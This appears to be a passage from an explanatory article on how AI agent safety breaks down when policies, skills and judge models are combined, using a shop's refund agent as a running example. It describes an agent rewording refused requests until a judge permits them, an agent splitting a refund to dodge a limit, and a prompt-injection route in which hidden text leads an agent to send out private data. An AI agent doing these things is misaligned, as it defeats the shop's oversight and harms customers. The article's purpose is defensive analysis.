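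### What combining algorithms no longer guarantee

A combining algorithm applies a fixed rule to the verdicts it receives and can't correct wrong ones. Deny-overrides is supposed to block any action that a policy forbids, but with judge models it blocks only the actions that a judge denies. If the night ban is the only rule against a refund and the fraud team's judge misses the violation, correct verdicts from the other three judges won't block the refund, because their policies permit it or don't apply.

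The other algorithms have similar weaknesses. Under permit-overrides, a single mistaken permit overrides every correct denial. Under first-applicable, if a judge wrongly finds its policy irrelevant, the decision passes to the next policy in the list. A system can also apply the wrong policy without using a judge model. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that chooses the policy closest in meaning to the conversation. The customer's wording can therefore affect which policy applies.

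Under deny-overrides, adding a policy should never allow anything that the existing policies blocked. This holds when a separate judge evaluates each policy, as long as the old verdicts stay the same. It can fail when one judge reads all the policies together, because adding a new skill's rules may lead it to permit something it had correctly denied under the fraud team's policy. The order of the policies shouldn't matter either, but it can change a single judge's verdict.

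XACML's treatment of errors also stops working, because it relies on the system detecting that a check has failed. A judge that misreads a policy returns an ordinary permit or deny, which the algorithm can't distinguish from a correct one. Some judges can return "review" to request a human decision. In Yang's study, one judge did so for 47 of the 560 actions. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether "review" counted as stopping the action, so a shop that uses this verdict needs to decide what happens to the action when no employee is available at 11 p.m.

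Finally, the same request may not always get the same answer. Even the judge can change. Yang requested one version of a Claude model and received an older one in 50 of 112 batches. In most of those cases, only a field in the response records revealed the change. Inconsistent answers are a particular problem with agents, because an agent often tries again after a refusal. If a judge correctly denies a late refund 98% of the time and its errors are independent from one attempt to the next, it will deny ten attempts in a row only 82% of the time. The risk may be lower when an agent repeats exactly the same request, since some judges rarely change their verdict on identical text, but an agent is likely to reword its request. The shop can prevent a repeated attempt from succeeding by recording the first denial and applying it to every later attempt to refund the same order, until an employee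 lifts it or the ban ends.

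## Which other failures appear only after policies are combined?

Better judges would prevent only some failures. Others happen even when every model reads its policy correctly. Inspecting each policy separately can't reveal these failures, and comparing rules in pairs still misses some of them.

### Three rules that work in pairs

At three in the afternoon, a customer complains that the $700 coffee machine she bought last week leaks. The night ban doesn't apply, so only the shop's first three rules matter. Customer service requires a full refund before the conversation ends, finance requires a manager who has read her record to approve it, and the privacy team forbids managers from reading customer records.

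| Rules in force | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Have a manager read the record and approve, then pay |
| 1 and 3 | Decline the refund |
| 2 and 3 | Pay $700 without asking a manager |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Nothing that complies |

If any two of the three teams met to compare their rules, they would find no problem.

The contradiction depends on two unstated assumptions. One is that the agent may not split the refund into two payments of $350, each below finance's limit. The other is that no manager read the customer's record earlier, while still working in support. An agent trying to obey all three rules might well discover that it can split the refund, which would make finance's limit useless.

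The logic is simple. Let *r* mean that the agent pays the refund and *m* that a manager reads the record. For this customer, the three rules amount to

*r* → *m*,  *r*,  ¬*m*

Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't. A longer chain can also produce a conflict. Suppose instead that managers may read records, but only with an access ticket (*t*), and the IT department has stopped issuing tickets. The rules are now *r* → *m*, *r*, *m* → *t* and ¬*t*, which conflict only when all four are combined. Each further link adds one rule to the smallest conflicting group, so checking every pair, or every group of three, can't guarantee that a set of policies is free of contradictions.

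A satisfiability solver can test all the rules together in one known situation by looking for a course of action that satisfies them. It is harder to search for an unknown situation in which every course of action breaks at least one rule. The formula for pairs of rules avoids this difficulty only because someone has already worked out which demands are incompatible.

### Two safe skills, one unsafe agent

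Combined policies can also cause harm when they don't contradict each other. Suppose the shop installs one skill that reads expense files on an employee's computer and another that sends data to an outside service. Neither skill can leak the files alone, but an agent with both can send them to a stranger. This is a joint capability, something an agent can do only because several components each supply part of it. The manager in the earlier example, who could both approve payments and sign cheques, also had a joint capability.

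Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal version. It describes a system by its capabilities and by rules for what they make possible together. To find everything an agent can reach from a starting set *A*, a program

1. looks for a rule whose preconditions are all in the set;
2. adds the capabilities which that rule produces;
3. repeats this until nothing new appears.

The result is the closure of *A*, written cl(*A*). If *F* is the set of forbidden capabilities, *A* is safe when cl(*A*) ∩ *F* = ∅.

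Spera's proof that safety can be lost needs only three capabilities and one rule. Let *u₁* be reading files, *u₂* sending data and *f* leaking files, which is forbidden. The rule is that *u₁* and *u₂* together produce *f*. Then

cl({*u₁*}) = {*u₁*}

cl({*u₂*}) = {*u₂*}

cl({*u₁*, *u₂*}) = {*u₁*, *u₂*, *f*}

Two skills that are each safe alone can be unsafe together, but only if some rule has at least two preconditions. If every rule had just one, anything the combined agent could reach would also be reachable by one of the skills alone, so testing the skills separately would be enough.

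Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new, since security researchers have studied for decades how people gain forbidden powers by combining permitted ones. The result matters because developers now assemble agents from parts that other people have checked only separately. Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks from two collections in which agents used several tools, and 42.6% of them included a step with more than one precondition. Most such steps are presumably harmless, as in Spera's travel example, where an agent can book a flight only after it has compared prices and checked visa requirements. The figure shows that the necessary structure is common, but it doesn't measure how often that structure leads to anything forbidden.

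Despite the theorem, combined systems can be checked quickly. A program can compute the closure of everything an agent has installed in time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list. Spera includes another theorem, which states that it is intractable in general to decide whether a given unsafe set is minimal, meaning that removing any one capability would make it safe. This appears to be a mistake, because a program could decide it quickly by computing one closure for the whole set and one with each capability removed. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be intractable, because there may be exponentially many, but a shop doesn't need the list to check its own agent.

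It does need the rules, because the closure will miss any dangerous combination that nobody has written down.

### How many pairs of skills are risky?

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for joint capabilities in 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Their tool, SkillReact, searches each skill's instructions and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data, using stored passwords or starting other programs. It then checks for ten forbidden combinations, including reading files and sending data.

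More than half of the skills, 869, already had a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and SkillReact flagged 47,075 of these (22.25%) because the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

Most of the flags were false alarms. SkillReact can assign a capability to a skill because of a phrase in its description, and its labels often differed from a language model's labels for the same skills. Wang and colleagues therefore had two language models and then a person review 200 flagged cases, 20 for each forbidden combination. After weighting the results by how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2% of flagged cases were real risks (95% confidence interval: 11.3% to 27.4%).

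The estimate depends heavily on a few verdicts. The person upheld only two of the 20 cases of reading files and sending data, a combination that accounts for 43% of all flagged cases. Upholding two more would have raised the overall figure to about 22.5%. The audit also covered only flagged cases, so it can't show how many real risks SkillReact missed.

Each case in this audit is one pair of skills matched with one forbidden combination, and many pairs match several combinations, so the 18.2% is not the share of flagged pairs that are risky. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of all 211,575 pairs are risky, assuming that a pair's matches are either all correct or all incorrect. Without that assumption, their estimate of real cases implies that at most 6.8% of pairs are risky.

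If 4% of pairs are risky, someone who chose 20 of the 651 skills at random would have about eight risky pairs. Real users choose skills for related work, which could make the number higher or lower.

Checking pairs of skills is enough for these ten combinations. Three of them need three capabilities, but each contains a smaller forbidden combination, so two of the skills would already trigger a flag. Checking pairs could miss a danger that arises only when three skills are combined. One example is what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can see private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages out. A stranger can hide an instruction in the text, and the agent may then send out the data. If three skills each supply one part, no two of them complete the trifecta. SkillReact's version leaves out exposure to strangers' text, because that depends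 on how an attack reaches the agent and isn't one of the eight capabilities.

In Wang and colleagues' behavioural tests, having the risky pair of skills installed did not make a model more likely to act on a harmful request. Whether it acted depended mainly on the model and the request. The counts also assume that every skill in a session has the same access. A business can close many of these paths by isolating skills or limiting where the agent may send data.

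### Connecting secure systems

Lists of capabilities show what an agent could do, but they are too coarse to show whether a particular connection between two components reveals a secret. Researchers studied this problem in the 1980s and 1990s for military computers that handled secret and unclassified information at the same time.

A system has deducibility security if a user without clearance can't rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs from what they observe. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, explain that two processes can each have this property and lose it when they are connected.

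A single device and a wire are enough to show how a connection can do this. The device receives two secret bits, *a* and *b*, and generates a random bit *r*. It sends *r* to a secret output and sends

*a* ⊕ *b* ⊕ *r*

to a public one, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Since *r* is random, the public output reveals nothing about *a* or *b*. Now someone runs a wire from the secret output to the second secret input, so that *b* equals *r*. The public output becomes

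*a* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *r* = *a*

and everyone can read the secret. The wire only carries secret data to a secret input, so anyone who inspected the device and the wire separately would approve both.

Daryl McCullough, who co-wrote the Romulus report, found a stronger property that still holds after components are connected. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) calls it restrictiveness and argues that if every component is restrictive, the system built from them is too. Later work showed that the way components are connected also matters. An older property, noninterference, means roughly that removing all secret inputs would leave the public outputs unchanged. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference still holds as long as there is no feedback, meaning that no component's output gets back to its own input. In *A General Theory of Composition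 for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) likewise found that security properties of this kind generally hold when components work side by side or in a line, but often fail with feedback.

Safety can therefore survive composition if the components have the right property. But nobody has proved such a property for skills written by strangers or for the language model that connects them. Agents also create feedback between tools, because the model may use one tool's output in a call to a second tool and then pass the second tool's answer back to the first.

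Tinto (1992), in *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, a report from the US government's computer security centre, recommends first writing a policy for the whole system, then dividing the responsibilities among the components and checking that together they enforce the policy. Tinto writes that "Composition does not occur by accident!" and compares starting with the components to connecting a video recorder, a carburettor and a toaster and then asking what policy they enforce. A shop takes much the same approach if it installs twenty skills and only then asks what its agent may do.

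### Information that gets lost between components

A failure can also occur when one component discards information that another needs. Google's Gemini CLI has a save_memory tool that stores a user's preferences. When a conversation becomes too long, the model follows a separate set of instructions to replace it with a summary in a fixed format. Mason found that this format had no field for saved preferences, although the summary was supposed to become the agent's only memory of the conversation.

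Each part does its own job correctly. Saving a preference and summarising a conversation are compatible, so comparing the two sets of instructions for contradictions wouldn't reveal the loss. A property-based test like those for telephone features could reveal it, but only if someone had required that saved preferences survive a summary.

In January 2026 Google fixed a different fault, which had made the summarising repeat endlessly, but the field was still missing that February. Mason read the instructions and the code but didn't run the agent, so the analysis doesn't rule out that another part of the program restores the preferences afterwards. It also doesn't show how many users were affected.

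A summary could also drop a safety report, which matters more than a preference. Suppose the shop keeps the earlier exemption of dangerous items from the night ban, and a skill from another company summarises long chats under three headings: product, price and request. A customer mentions early on that her kettle gave her a shock. By 11 p.m. the summary contains only "kettle, $40, refund", and the agent refuses to pay. The exemption is clear, and the agent applies the ban correctly to the facts it still has. The skill's author had no reason to include a heading for danger, because they had never seen the shop policy that contains the exemption.

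### Answers that can't all be right

Sometimes the components' answers are inconsistent with each other even though nothing is missing. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) describes four models that each estimated the probability that one kind of company would have the largest US AI stock-market launch of 2026. The four kinds were infrastructure companies, developers of AI models, application companies and all others. Exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 2.50. Each probability was possible on its own, and no model was told that the others were covering the remaining cases.

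Kotawala measures such a failure by the distance to the nearest consistent set of answers. For *m* outcomes of which exactly one must happen, this is

|*p₁* + *p₂* + … + *pₘ* − 1| / √*m*

provided that the correction doesn't make any probability negative. In the example the distance is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. The correction subtracts an equal share of the excess, here 0.375, from each probability.

The main experiment used 1,876 groups of related questions and assigned each question at random to one of four models. The answers were inconsistent in 94% of groups where exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, 66% of pairs made of a statement and its opposite, 43% of groups built on "A or B", and 33% of groups built on "A and B".

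Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were inconsistent in 97.8% of the groups with exactly one true outcome, but their inconsistencies were smaller, with an average distance of 0.072 compared with 0.118. These percentages count every inconsistency, however small. Only 43.3% of the stronger models' results had a distance above 0.05.

The inconsistency was only partly due to using different models. When Kotawala used separate runs of one model instead, 22% to 60% of the average distance remained, depending on the type of question. In another test, each model received the full list of outcomes, the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, and the other models' first answers. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298 over 20 groups, but every group remained inconsistent.

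These experiments concern forecasts, but an agent's policies can also depend on probability estimates. Suppose three teams at a shop each use a separate judge model to assess who damaged a kettle, and each team acts if its judge's estimate is above 50%. The purchasing team's judge gives a 60% probability that the manufacturer did it, the delivery team's judge gives 60% for the courier, and the fraud team's judge gives 60% for the customer. The shop then bills two companies for the same damage and refuses the customer a refund. The nearest consistent estimates are one third each, at which no team would have acted.

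Kotawala proves that components that each give consistent answers are guaranteed to form a consistent whole only if nothing links the answers of one to those of another. Where there is a link, a program can correct the numbers in about a millisecond, but someone has to specify the link, as Kotawala did in the experiments. In the shop, somebody would first have to notice that three teams' judges were each answering part of the same question. The correction makes the answers consistent but not necessarily true, although in the experiments it improved the forecasts slightly on average.

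### When every instruction adds a little work

Instructions can be correct and compatible but still too numerous. Suppose ten teams each require the shop's agent to ask one question before it pays a refund. One team wants the order number, and another wants to know how the item was packed. Each rule is reasonable, but a customer now has to answer ten questions to get $40 back, and many will give up.

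*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested several coding agents on programming tasks to see whether the instruction files developers keep in code repositories help. The agents followed the instructions well, and as a result explored the code and tested their work more thoroughly, but the files didn't significantly improve their performance.

Mason cites less favourable figures from the same study. Files written by language models caused agents to complete a smaller share of tasks, raised running costs by 20–23%, and increased the amount of reasoning text by 14–22%. By Mason's account, the study concluded that "unnecessary requirements make tasks harder". That fits Huang and colleagues' finding that redundant instructions alone made an agent less successful. But some of the repository files may also have contained contradictions, so the number of instructions isn't the only possible cause.

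The evidence is also mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents* (2026) mentions another study in which instruction files saved OpenAI's Codex agents time and text, but that study didn't control for how the instructions reached the agents. The 2026 paper makes this its main variable. It gives one group of agents a whole file at the start and another group a hint about where to look up information, and it removes the original file from the repository so that the agents can't find it there. Looking information up when needed is closer to how agents load skills.

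An author who tests a skill alone will see what it adds and perhaps a small increase in cost. Only the business that installs all the skills sees the total cost. It can measure each skill's contribution by running the same tasks with every skill installed and then with one removed at a time, while checking that the agent still follows the rules that matter. Twenty skills require 21 rounds of tests. However, this method underestimates the cost of duplicates. If finance and the fraud team both require the agent to confirm the customer's address, removing only one team's rule saves nothing because the agent must still ask under the other.
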